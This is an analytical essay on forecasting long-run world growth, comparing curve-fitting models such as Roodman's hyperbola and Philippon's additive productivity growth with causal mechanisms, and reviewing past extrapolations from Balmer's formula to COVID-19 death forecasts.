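Christiano's main argument against separate growth modes was that they have more parameters, the numbers a forecaster can adjust to improve the fit. A sum of three exponentials has six parameters, a starting size and a growth rate for each mode, plus any for the errors. Roodman's model has four, including one for the size of the shocks. The model with more parameters should fit better even if it is wrong, so a slightly better fit is not a reason to prefer it.

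Probability theory can be used to calculate how much better the fit has to be. Suppose one model says that growth never changed abruptly, and another says that it changed in two particular centuries out of the last hundred. There are 4,950 possible pairs of centuries, so if the second model doesn't specify the pair in advance, each pair gets 1/4,950 of its probability. If one pair fits the data very well and the others fit so badly that they add almost nothing, that pair has to make the data 4,950 times as likely as the first model does for the data to support both models equally. In Christiano's terms, three exponentials in general might seem as plausible as smooth acceleration, but any particular set of three has to start out much less plausible.

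This penalty depends on what people knew before they looked at the data. If archaeologists already had strong evidence of abrupt changes in two particular centuries, the model would no longer spread its probability over 4,950 pairs. Garfinkel thinks historians have such evidence, because foraging, farming and industrial economies worked so differently. Christiano objected that the idea of distinct revolutions is partly folklore, based on the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel criticises in the population figures. Another commenter found the argument from parameters only mildly convincing, because what we know about similar systems could easily outweigh a difference in complexity.

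Simplicity is therefore a good reason not to add a new growth mode whenever the data deviate from a curve, but it is a weaker reason to believe that one equation has governed growth since 10,000 BCE, especially because that equation's errors are not independent.

### What counts as a good fit?

Roodman raised a different difficulty for everyone in the debate. A curve never goes exactly through the data, so each model consists of a curve plus errors:

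observed output = curve + error

If a forecaster assumes nothing about the errors, any curve will fit, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. The claim that one curve fits better than another then has no clear meaning.

Suppose someone claims that world population has followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off in 1950. Population has kept growing since then, so it has been above the curve by a growing amount. If yearly deviations from the curve are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of twenty positive ones in a row is about one in a million, so such a run is strong evidence against the curve. But someone who allows deviations to persist for centuries could keep the curve and describe everything since 1950 as one long deviation from it.

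Roodman can't tell whether the lack of acceleration in growth over the last fifty years is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause". In his model as written, errors don't persist that long, so the recent run of lower-than-predicted growth counts against it. If he changed the model to allow century-long pauses, it would fit recent growth better, but it would also give less reason to expect a growth explosion in this century rather than a later one.

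A clear account of a model's errors lets people discover that the model is wrong, as Roodman did with his own, but it doesn't identify the right replacement. The runs of high and low errors in his results could come from separate growth modes, from long random swings around a hyperbola, or from a hyperbolic process that ended around 1960. Roodman accepts that growth may speed up in episodes and that these episodes may all be in the past.

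### Growth in equal steps

Evidence from recent decades supports another curve. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) studies total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. If a factory starts making 10% more cars with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 10%. Philippon finds that TFP grows in roughly equal steps rather than exponentially, as economists usually assume. This corresponds to a B of −1.

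If US productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has risen by about 0.0245 every year since. That yearly gain was growth of 2.45% at first, but only 1.2% by the time productivity had doubled, about 40 years later. On this account, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists happened because the yearly gain stayed the same while productivity rose.

Philippon imagines two forecasters in 1983 who have data going back to 1947. One believes in exponential growth and the other in equal yearly steps, and both curves fit the data about equally well. If productivity starts at 1 in 1947 and rises by 0.0245 a year, it reaches 1.88 in 1983. An exponential curve through the same two endpoints stays within about 5% of that straight line between those years. By 2019, the exponential curve reaches 3.5 and the straight line 2.8. Actual productivity followed the straight line. Philippon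 warns that the fit to data a forecaster already has "always looks deceptively good", and recommends at least ten years of later data to distinguish the two curves.

The result holds for more than one country and starting date. In US data from 1890 to 2019, the exponential model's errors are about 25% larger than the additive model's for forecasts ten years ahead and about 45% larger for forecasts twenty years ahead. Philippon also finds that the additive model forecasts better in all 23 countries he examines.

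Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare exponential and additive growth using a method that shifts weight towards whichever model has forecast better. For the United States, they start with a 90% weight on exponential growth. The weights hardly change until about the 1970s, but by 2022, when the data end, almost all the weight is on additive growth. The additive model also does better in most of the other countries, with Ireland a notable exception.

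The additive model won because it forecast better. Simplicity can't explain the result, because the two models have the same number of parameters. In the 1950s, the economist Robert Solow assumed that growth was exponential, and Jones and colleagues think this was reasonable at the time. When they use only the data Solow had, from 1909 to 1949, the weights barely change, so forty years of data were not enough to choose between two curves that would later diverge widely.

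The paper does not treat a weight near 100% as proof that the additive model is true. The standard formula for such weights assumes that one of the two models is exactly right, which the paper considers implausible. The formula can also turn a modest difference in forecasting scores into odds of 20 to 1, so the paper uses a cautious version that reduces such odds to about 2 to 1. It rejects strongly exponential growth but accepts that productivity could follow a curve that bends upward more gently.

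Additive productivity growth is consistent with a long acceleration in world output. The main tests of additive growth cover about 130 years at most, and total factor productivity (TFP) excludes output growth that comes from adding workers and machines. Even when productivity rises in equal steps, output per worker rises by larger and larger amounts, because a more productive economy also builds up more capital.

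Over longer periods, the steps have changed size. In British income per person before 1890, Philippon finds one change between 1650 and 1700 and another around 1830. The steps in US productivity changed size again around 1930, after the spread of electricity. Between these dates growth is close to a straight line, so most of the acceleration comes from the changes in step size. Someone looking at the whole period could easily mistake it for a smooth upward curve.

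The additive model leads to a very different forecast from Roodman's. If the steps stay at 0.0245, US productivity will be growing at about 0.65% a year by 2060, and the rate will keep falling towards zero even though people continue to get richer. If there is another change like the one around 1930, growth will speed up, but the model does not predict when that might happen.

### What a backtest can settle

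A backtest is better than a close fit to past data because it exposes a curve that bends the wrong way after the data used to fit it end. The additive model did better than the exponential one on this test. But like Hanson's test on data up to 1900, a backtest is much less useful when the process changes. Neither productivity model could have predicted the larger steps that began in the 1930s, and for a time the forecasts from both were too low. For China, where productivity started to rise strongly around 1980 after a period of stagnation, Jones and colleagues found that neither model was clearly better.

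The long-run forecasts depend mainly on whether there will be another change like the industrial revolution, and backtests contain very few such changes. Roodman's tests include only that one, and his model underestimated it.

Jones and colleagues also estimate how long it takes to tell two curves apart. An exponential and a straight line that start with the same growth rate g differ by roughly (gt)²/2 after t years. If growth is 2% a year and measurement errors are typically 1%, the difference reaches twice the typical error after about ten years.

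The same approach works for exponential and hyperbolic growth in world output. Suppose both curves start at 3% growth, B is 0.55, and output is typically 1.5% away from the curve. If the errors are temporary, so that a bad year doesn't lower output in later years, the gap between the curves reaches twice the typical error after about 10 years. If the shocks are permanent and build up from year to year, it takes about 20 years. Both calculations assume the forecaster knows the starting growth rate exactly. In practice she has to estimate it from the same data, so she would need to wait longer.

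## What a causal mechanism adds

Suppose the water in a reservoir drops by a metre a month from April to July. Someone who has only the readings would expect it to drop another metre in August and every month after that. Someone who knows that farmers are pumping the water onto their maize can predict that the drop will stop at harvest. It will stop sooner if the farmers switch off their pumps, which an observer could notice before the readings changed. And if the council pays half the farmers to leave their fields fallow next year, the level should drop about half as fast, although the council has never tried this.

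A curve fitted to the readings contains none of this. The effect of a new policy is especially hard to predict from past data, a problem economists call the Lucas critique, after an argument Robert Lucas made in 1976. In the 1950s and 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that governments could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern held partly because people did not expect the inflation. As inflation rose year after year, workers and firms came to expect it and built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together. Lucas concluded that a relation found under one policy may not hold under another, because people may behave differently.

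### More people, more ideas

The best-known mechanism for the long acceleration in growth is the feedback loop between people, ideas and output. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this loop into a short model. It starts with output:

output = A × p^a

A is the level of technology and p is the population. The exponent a is less than 1 because the amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Judging from Kremer's figures, a is probably about two-thirds or a little more. At two-thirds, income per person is A / p^(1/3), which falls as the population grows if technology stays the same.

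The model then adds Malthus's assumption that population grows until income returns to subsistence. A 1% improvement in technology therefore eventually supports about 3% more people at the same income.

The last part concerns ideas. A way of storing grain costs the same to invent whether a thousand farmers use it or a million. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are, and that everyone can use the result. Twice as many people then improve technology twice as fast:

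growth rate of technology = g × p

Here g is how productive each person is at research. Since each 1% improvement supports 3% more people, population grows three times as fast as technology:

growth rate of population = 3 × g × p

If 100 million people improve technology by 0.02% a year, the population grows by 0.06% a year. When the population reaches 200 million, the rates double to 0.04% and 0.12%. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, but Kremer derives it from assumptions about people and land instead of choosing it to fit the record.

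His population figures allow a rough check. If the model were exactly right, the last column of this table would be constant.

| Period | Population at start | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1–200 | 170 million | 0.056% | 0.33% |
| 1700–1750 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.54% |
| 1900–1920 | 1,625 million | 0.83% | 0.51% |
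| 1960–1970 | 3,019 million | 2.0% | 0.67% |
| 1980–1990 | 4,450 million | 1.8% | 0.41% |

The last column varies by a factor of about three while population grows more than a thousandfold. The table leaves out some bad centuries, though. In Kremer's figures, population did not grow between 200 and 400, and it shrank during the Black Death.

A hyperbola would fit these figures equally well whatever had caused them, but Kremer could test other consequences of his mechanism separately. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people should have improved their technology and grown faster, and Kremer finds that they did. Few societies were isolated for long enough to compare, so this is modest evidence, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the world curve. Historians can also check single links in the loop. In England before 1800, and in Sweden in the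 18th and 19th centuries, higher incomes raised fertility and lowered mortality, which supports the Malthusian link.

Even someone who accepts the whole loop can't tell from it when the curve will reach infinity. Kremer also considers a version, based on work by the economist Charles Jones, in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. B then falls from 1 to about two-thirds. For an economy growing at 3% a year, this would move that date from 33 years away to 50.

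### The link that broke

Between the 1960s and the 1980s, world population rose by 47%. Kremer's simple model implies that its growth rate should also have risen by 47%, from 2.0% to about 3.0% a year, but the actual rate fell to 1.8%.

Kremer explains this by relaxing the Malthusian assumption in two ways. First, population takes time to grow, so once technology improves faster than families can multiply, income stays above subsistence and keeps rising. Second, above some level of income, families have fewer children as they get richer. More people still produce more ideas, and ideas still raise output, but the extra output now makes people richer instead of more numerous. So the loop that speeds up population growth eventually raises incomes enough to slow it down.

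Kremer published this explanation decades after the growth rate had peaked, so it was not a successful forecast. But a forecaster who knew about the loop would have known to watch whether higher output still led to more people. In the richest countries, fertility had been falling while incomes rose since about 1880, some eighty years before world population growth peaked. That was a sign that the link from output to people could fail, although the baby boom after the Second World War made it easier to dismiss. World population totals showed no such sign in 1960, because growth in the 1950s had been the fastest yet.

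### The forecast for 13 November 2026

In November 1960, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois forecast in the journal *Science* that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, leaving out any that seemed merely to repeat another source. The curve that fitted best was:

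population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the exact day was not a serious claim. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying the day was a joke because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

The paper also argues that predictions of the date had become more accurate over time. Using the same formula and the data available in their own day, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960, forecasters had to extend the curve only 4% beyond the last data point. But that 4% is measured in years, and the formula required infinitely many doublings of the population in the 69 years after 1958, when there had been only about four since the year 1.

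Von Foerster and colleagues also proposed a mechanism to explain their curve. In most animal populations, more individuals means more competition for food, so growth slows as numbers rise. But people can communicate, so they can form coalitions. The paper compares humanity to a single player in a game against nature, who plays better as the coalition grows. Its authors assumed that the growth rate rises with the number of people, and the hyperbola follows from that assumption.

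Von Foerster and his co-authors did not expect the population to become infinite. Their forecast described what would happen if population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe it literally. They wrote the paper to argue for birth control. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady by keeping the average family to just over two children, and mentioned heavy taxes on larger families as one possibility.

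Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that people who treat von Foerster's paper as a failed prophecy overlook its humour. That is fair about the date. But its authors also concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep up with population for at least three more generations, and they thought that only a deliberate and extraordinarily difficult effort would stop the acceleration. They meant these claims seriously, and they turned out to be wrong. Population growth slowed without any worldwide peoplo-stat. China limited family size by law, but fertility also fell in many countries that did not.

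The formula did surprisingly well, tracking the actual population until the 1990s (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*). But by 2016 it implied that the population was doubling every five years. It gives about 47 billion people for the start of 2023, when there were about 8 billion. On 13 November 2026 there were still fewer than 9 billion.

Having a mechanism did not make the forecast reliable, because nobody had tested the mechanism against anything except the curve. Any explanation in which growth speeds up as the population rises would have fitted the 24 estimates equally well. The mechanism also combined births and deaths in a single growth rate, which the paper treats as reflecting living standards. It therefore could not account for people who live better and have fewer children.

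### When hyperbolic growth ended

Hyperbolic growth appears as a straight line on a graph of 1 divided by the population. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) plots this for the years from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds a nearly straight line from about 1700 to 2000, which if extended would imply an infinite population in 2030. Since 2000, the population has grown more slowly than this line implies. Before 1700, growth sped up much more slowly. If that earlier curve had continued, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, and the curve would not reach infinity until 3130. If this analysis is right, von Foerster and colleagues fitted a single curve to two different processes.

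Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, put the break much earlier, about six decades ago. The two results are compatible, because Yakovenko looks at the size of the population and Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues at its growth rate. By the mid-1970s, the world's population was already growing more slowly than the 1960 formula required. But it was then more than 10% above the formula's curve, which took about another twenty years to catch up. So the slowdown appeared in growth rates before it appeared in totals. A forecaster with no mechanism could have seen it too, but would have had less reason to think it was more than a pause.

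Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels. In his account, coal and oil allowed the population to grow, and a larger population extracted more of both. He supports this with the finding that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000, by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people. This is weak evidence for the mechanism, because more people burning more fuel would produce much the same pattern even if something else, such as better medicine, had caused the population to grow.

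The larger problem is that his mechanism explains growth but not its end. Yakovenko acknowledges that the equations linking population and fuel do not describe how growth toward infinity stops. He adds the ending with a mathematical technique that physicists use to keep two curves from crossing. This produces a symmetrical peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects the population to peak in the mid-2080s.

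Yakovenko's curve fits three centuries of data very well, but counting births and deaths is enough to rule out the fall it predicts. The curve has the population shrinking by 2.4 billion over those 32 years. About 60 million people die each year, and at that rate the population would shrink by only 1.9 billion even if nobody had any children. Deaths will become more frequent as the population ages, but births would still have to almost stop for the prediction to come true.

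### Why Roodman's forecast needs the broken link

Roodman's equation for world output doesn't include population, but Tom Davidson, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, argues that it still depends on the link between rising output and rising population, which no longer holds. For growth to accelerate as output rises, the extra output has to create more of whatever produces growth. For most of history that meant more people. In principle, growth could accelerate with a constant population if research were productive enough, but the steady growth of the last hundred years suggests that it isn't.

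Davidson prefers semi-endogenous growth models, in which each 1% improvement in technology takes more research than the one before. If each improvement takes 2% more researchers than the last, technology can keep growing at 1% a year only if the number of researchers grows by 2% a year. These models would explain why growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for over a century despite far more people and far more research. They would also explain why growth accelerated earlier, when extra output still led to more people. If world population levels off, as most demographers expect, the models imply that growth will gradually slow.

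AI workers might restore the link between output and the number of workers. If an economy could spend its extra output on machines that do people's work, more output would again mean more workers and more ideas. Davidson would then trust Roodman's model more. But the model can't be used to predict when this will happen, because it assumes the link never broke. A forecaster who uses Roodman's curve to predict when transformative AI will arrive is therefore relying on a result that holds only once such AI exists.

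The new loop also would not have to run at the old speed. Copying a program takes very little time, whereas raising and training a person takes about twenty years. But AI workers might need expensive hardware, and people might refuse to give them some tasks. The Lucas critique applies here because the historical value of B describes a world in which people did all the research.

### Are mechanisms too easy to invent?

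Hanson distrusts arguments of this kind. In late 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, in a series of blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). They mainly disagreed about whether a single AI could suddenly improve itself enough to take over the world, but much of the debate was about when to trust a mechanism over a trend.

Yudkowsky asked why Hanson's growth transitions had happened and whether the same causes were still at work. He wrote that, without an answer, nobody should be surprised if the series stopped, as a long rise in house prices had just done. Hanson replied that he gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as it had.

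For problems that resemble many earlier ones, Yudkowsky accepts the outside view, a forecast based on how similar cases turned out. For something new, he thinks people should reason about causes, even if they reach only loose conclusions such as "this should speed up". He calls this the weak inside view, an inside view being a forecast from the particulars of a case. His example is Moore's law, the long-running trend for the power of computer chips to double about every two years. Human engineers produced that trend. If machines that think a million times faster replaced them, Yudkowsky would expect progress to speed up regardless of the past trend, but he declines to say by how much.

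Hanson answered that it is "easy, way too easy" to generate new mechanisms and theories. He thought people should test them on familiar matters before applying them to distant ones such as the far future. For example, an astronomer who explains the empty regions of space by inventing a new kind of matter that fills them should look for some of it nearby before believing the explanation.

Yudkowsky reasonably asked how observers who lived before humans could have foreseen human intelligence using only ideas they had already tested. Hanson conceded that some might not have had enough evidence to do so. People who follow Hanson's rule may therefore miss an event unlike anything before it. But this doesn't make an untested mechanism more likely to be right. The same observers could have imagined many other things that might transform the world, and nearly all of those guesses would have been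 wrong.

The other reply was that mechanisms which pass the same tests can lead to different forecasts. The data on computer chips fit theories in which progress depends on the passage of time, on investment, or on how much thinking engineers do. These theories give different forecasts only when something changes, for example if engineers start to think faster. Yudkowsky also criticised an economic theory in which people make new ideas by combining three old ones. A hundred ideas give 161,700 possible combinations of three, so there are always more possibilities than people to explore them. The theory fits the data only because of that surplus, so any other theory with a surplus of ideas would fit equally well.

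This objection also applies to Kremer's theory. Until recently only people did research, so history can't show whether growth depended on the number of people or on the amount of thinking. If it depended on thinking, AI systems doing research would contribute too, and Davidson's repaired loop could work much like the old one. The loop might not work that way if growth depended on something else that comes with people, such as a larger market for inventions.

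Yudkowsky wondered how often causal reasoning had beaten extrapolation when the two conflicted, and couldn't think of a case. World population after 1960 comes close. Extrapolating the curve suggested ever faster growth, while falling fertility in rich countries suggested that growth would slow, and fertility was the better guide. But this is a single case chosen with hindsight, and people could already see the mechanism at work in several countries, whereas nobody had seen a self-improving AI in 2008.

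### Labour made in factories

In a later post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson made his objection more specific. If thousands of factors affect growth, there are millions of possible feedback loops between them. For example, denser cities may produce more innovation, and innovation may allow taller buildings, which make cities denser still. Yet Hanson counts only about five jumps to a faster growth rate in all of history, including those in genomes and animal brains before humans, so almost none of the loops people can imagine has caused one. Pointing out that smarter machines could design even smarter machines is therefore not enough to show that this loop would cause another jump.

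With 2,000 factors there are about two million pairs, so if five pairs had caused jumps, a typical pair would have about a one in 400,000 chance of causing one. But this calculation treats all loops alike. A loop that could replace most human labour, which earns more than half of all income, deserves far more attention than one involving tall buildings. Recognising this requires some knowledge of how the economy works, so counting loops can't entirely replace causal reasoning.

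Hanson reasons causally himself when he proposes his own candidate for the next jump. Factories can make enough equipment to double their capital within a few weeks or months. The economy grows much more slowly than this because equipment needs workers, and factories can't make workers. If they could make substitutes for almost all human workers, equipment and labour could grow together. Economists call the result an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital:

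output = A × K

Here K is the stock of machines, including those that replace workers, and A is how much each unit of K produces in a year. Suppose the machines could build a complete copy of themselves every two months. If the economy reinvested everything, output would double every two months, and if it reinvested half, output would double about every four months. The growth rate would be much higher than today's but constant, so this would be a new exponential mode, not a hyperbola. Hanson thinks the economy could double every month or so.

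This mechanism passes part of Hanson's own test. The estimate of a month comes from how fast factories make equipment today, which people can observe, not from the ratios between past growth modes. But that figure leaves out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, which take years to build. The word "almost" also matters, because if every product still needed ten minutes of human work, the available minutes would limit total output, however many machines there were. The forecast depends on machines replacing nearly all workers, and nobody has seen an economy in which that has happened.

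### How much a partial mechanism helps

A mechanism tested only on the curve it was meant to explain adds little to what the curve already shows, and may make a forecaster too confident. Von Foerster and colleagues had only this kind of mechanism in 1960. Kremer's mechanism is better supported, because evidence from isolated societies and family records bears on particular links in it. It is incomplete and doesn't predict when growth will accelerate again, but it does show which link stopped holding, and so what a forecaster who expects another acceleration should look for.

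A partial mechanism also lets a forecaster divide one hard question into smaller ones. Suppose she thinks growth will accelerate sharply this century only if machines can replace nearly all workers. She gives that a 40% chance, and a 50% chance that sharp acceleration would follow, so her overall forecast is 20%. Both numbers could be badly wrong. But if machines take over one kind of work after another, she can raise the first number years before world output changes, and if new power stations turn out to take a decade to build, she can lower the second. Someone who got the same 20% by extending a curve would have to wait for the output figures to revise it.

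## How forecasts made without a mechanism have turned out

### Four spectral lines and six planets

Glowing hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, which appear as separate lines when a prism spreads the light out. By the 1880s physicists had measured several of these lines very accurately, but nobody knew what produced them. Johann Balmer's *Note on the Spectral Lines of Hydrogen* (1885) still gives a formula for them, with a constant that comes from Anders Ångström's measurements of four lines:

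wavelength = 3645.6 × m² / (m² − 4)

Wavelengths are in ten-billionths of a metre, and m is 3, 4, 5 or 6. When m is 3, the formula gives 6562.1, and Ångström had measured 6562.10. The other three lines match almost as well. Values of m from 7 to 11 give five more lines, in the ultraviolet. According to Le Moyne College's *Balmer spectral series*, these matched other scientists' observations quite well, and in the measurements listed in *Balmer’s formula* the largest gap is less than 0.1%.

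Niels Bohr supplied a mechanism 28 years later. In his model of the atom, an electron gives off light when it drops from one permitted orbit to another. *Early Atomic Models* (2012) describes how Bohr used this model to calculate the spectrum from fundamental constants. The theory also covered other series of lines, including infrared ones that Friedrich Paschen had observed in 1908. The formula had already worked for its own series before anyone knew the mechanism.

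Four data points were enough because they were accurate to about one part in 40,000 and the formula had only one constant to adjust. Hydrogen, like Norton's bismuth, is an element, so a line measured in one laboratory will be in the same place in every other. The record of world output has more data points, but they are far less accurate and repeatable.

A rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun, which Johann Titius published in 1766 and Johann Bode made famous, did well for eighty years and then failed. If the Earth's distance is 1, the rule is:

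distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × k

Here k is 0 for Mercury and then 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The rule fitted all six planets known at the time to within 5%, but it also gave a distance of 2.8, where no planet was known. In 1781 William Herschel discovered Uranus at 19.2, close to the rule's 19.6. Neighbouring distances in this part of the series differ by about a factor of two, so a planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale would have a 6% chance of being this close to one of them. Bode urged astronomers to search the gap at 2.8, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres at 2.77. But Neptune, discovered in 1846, is at 30.1, while the rule gives 38.8.

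By 1802, the Titius-Bode rule for planets' distances from the Sun had been right in two predictions out of two, although Ceres turned out to be just the largest of many asteroids. That record justified looking for planets where the rule put them, since looking took little effort, but it did not make the next prediction safe. Urbain Le Verrier worked out where in the sky to find Neptune from the way its gravity disturbed Uranus, and astronomers found it within a degree of that spot. He had started from the Titius-Bode rule when estimating Neptune's distance, and his estimate was much too large.

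### A ceiling for the American population

In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed, of Johns Hopkins University, fitted a logistic curve to the 13 US censuses from 1790 to 1910. The curve levels off at 197 million people. In *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940) compared this forecast with three later censuses and then refitted the curve to all 16, which lowered the ceiling to 184 million. The table compares both curves, in millions of people, with the counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

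| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

The original forecast stayed within 4% of the census for forty years after its last data point, which is a very good result for a curve with three constants. Then the baby boom carried the population away from it, and by 1970 there were more Americans than the supposed maximum. (The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, but these add less than 1%.)

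Refitting made the forecast worse. Growth had been slow during the Depression, so the new data lowered the ceiling just before growth recovered. The original ceiling was also poorly supported. The midpoint of the 1920 curve falls in 1914, so all 13 counts came from its first half, and Pearl and Reed had to infer the second half from a slight slowing in the first. A logistic curve that Texas A&M fitted to the counts up to 2000 has a higher ceiling, 443 million, but it puts the 1790 population at nearly 8 million, twice the actual number.

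Pearl and Reed had a partial mechanism. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints their reasoning that growth in a limited area should depend on the number of people already there and on how many more the area could support. This is plausible, but like von Foerster's idea about coalitions, it explains little about what would change the trend. They had no independent measure of how many people the United States could support, so they had to estimate the limit from the curve.

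They did warn that the forecast would hold only without a "cataclysmic alteration" of circumstances, and promised a new curve if conditions changed. In 1940 Pearl and colleagues admitted that they couldn't tell whether the latest error was a passing fluctuation or the start of a new trend. The warning was sensible, but it made the theory hard to refute, because its defenders could blame any large error on changed conditions.

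The British statistician Udny Yule pointed out in 1925 that the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the beginning. A population whose growth rate keeps rising therefore can't be following a single logistic curve. Yule suggested that such a population might be moving into a cycle of faster growth, as when an agricultural country starts to develop industry. If so, a ceiling estimated during one cycle may not apply to the next, and the curve doesn't show when the next cycle will start.

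### Two epidemics

William Farr, a 19th-century English statistician, noticed that epidemics tend to rise and fall in a roughly symmetrical bell curve. In a bell curve, the ratio of each year's cases to the previous year's falls by the same percentage every year, and forecasters can use this pattern to project future cases.

In 1990 Dennis Bregman and Alexander Langmuir applied the rule to AIDS in the United States, using about six years of data up to 1987. According to *Lessons from previous predictions of HIV/AIDS in the United States and Japan*, each year's growth ratio was 0.8647 times the previous year's. So if cases doubled in one year, they would multiply by 1.73 in the next, then by 1.50, 1.29, 1.12 and 0.97, when the epidemic would begin to shrink. A bell curve with this factor puts 95% of all cases within about ten years.

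Bregman and Langmuir forecast that US AIDS cases would peak in late 1988 and total about 200,000. By late 1995 doctors had reported more than 500,000. A wider official definition of AIDS had raised the count, but it doesn't explain most of the gap. People already knew enough about the mechanism to doubt the forecast. Health officials estimated in 1990 that about a million Americans carried HIV. Without treatment, HIV typically takes around ten years to cause AIDS, so most of those people would fall ill after the forecast peak.

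The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, used a similar bell curve for daily deaths from COVID-19 in the spring of 2020. As Roodman describes it, the IHME took the curve's shape from Wuhan and Italy, fitted the early part to American data and projected the rest. In late March it forecast about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000. In early April it lowered the forecast to about 60,000. The count passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 by early August. The first forecast was too low, but its range included the eventual count. As with Pearl and Reed's ceiling, new data then moved the central estimate further from the eventual count.

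The IHME had a reason to avoid mechanisms. Most early forecasts came from models that track how people catch the virus and then recover or die. *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* explains that these models generally projected millions of deaths unless governments took countermeasures, and could not account for changes in people's behaviour. A curve of actual deaths includes the effects of such changes. But Wuhan's curve also included the effects of a lockdown stricter than any American state's.

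In May the IHME combined its curve with a model of transmission. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* criticises transmission models as well, so the curve's failure doesn't show that a model with a mechanism would have forecast better.

Roodman argues that the usual criticism of the IHME's curve-fitting applies less easily to his own model of world output, since standard growth theory leads to a similar equation once it allows for investment in technology. The distinction is fair, but Pearl and Reed's forecast failed despite having a theoretical basis, and Roodman's theoretical basis depends on a link between output and population that no longer holds.

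### Why these cases don't give a success rate

The success rate among these cases, two in five, is not a reliable estimate of how often extrapolation works, because people remember the cases for how they turned out. Suppose forecasters have extended unexplained patterns 1,000 times and been right 100 times. If historians remember half the successes and 2% of the failures, they will know of 50 successes and 18 failures, so a true success rate of 10% will look like 74%. If failures by famous scientists make better stories, the bias could go the other way.

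Whether a case counts as a success also depends on when someone checks it. The Titius-Bode rule was successful in 1801 but had failed by 1846, and Pearl and Reed's curve was still accurate in 1950.

The failed forecasts by Pearl and Reed, Bregman and Langmuir, and the IHME all predicted a levelling-off or decline that had not yet appeared in the data for the population concerned. Assuming that growth will continue can also fail, as it did when von Foerster and colleagues forecast world population.

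Many forecasts also leave no record to check. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* covers 386 models, but only seven met all the conditions for evaluation, which included having published dated copies of earlier forecasts. To estimate a success rate, researchers need a large set of forecasts chosen without regard to outcome, and must decide in advance how far ahead to look and how to measure errors.

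### Hindcasts of technology costs

Farmer and Lafond came much closer to this standard. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals, milk and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Costs fell by about 39% a year for transistors and about 2% a year for milk in the United States. They then backtested a simple rule on these records, a procedure they call hindcasting.

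Each hindcast used only six years of data and projected the average annual change up to 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond did this for every technology and every possible starting year, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Because these forecasts overlap heavily, they amount to far fewer than 6,391 independent tests. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond compared the errors with those from simulated data, where the forecasts overlap in the same way.

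If costs followed a simple random walk with drift, the typical error 20 years ahead would be about nine times the typical error one year ahead. The hindcast errors grew with the horizon at about that pace, but squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implied. This is probably because surprises tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by adding one number to the model. They chose its value to match the errors, which partly explains the good fit, although the same value had to fit the errors at all 20 horizons.

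Errors also fell as the record used for each forecast grew from 4 annual changes to 16, by about as much as they would if each technology's trend were stable. Some technologies' trends changed abruptly, and the measured errors include those cases. The paper concludes that such breaks are "not so large and so common" that they make forecasting impossible.

The results probably overstate the forecasts' accuracy a little. Farmer and Lafond used the full records to decide which technologies had improved and left out the rest, which a forecaster at the time could not have done. The 13 they excluded include nuclear power, whose costs rose. Even among the technologies they kept, costs at longer horizons tended to fall slightly less than forecast.

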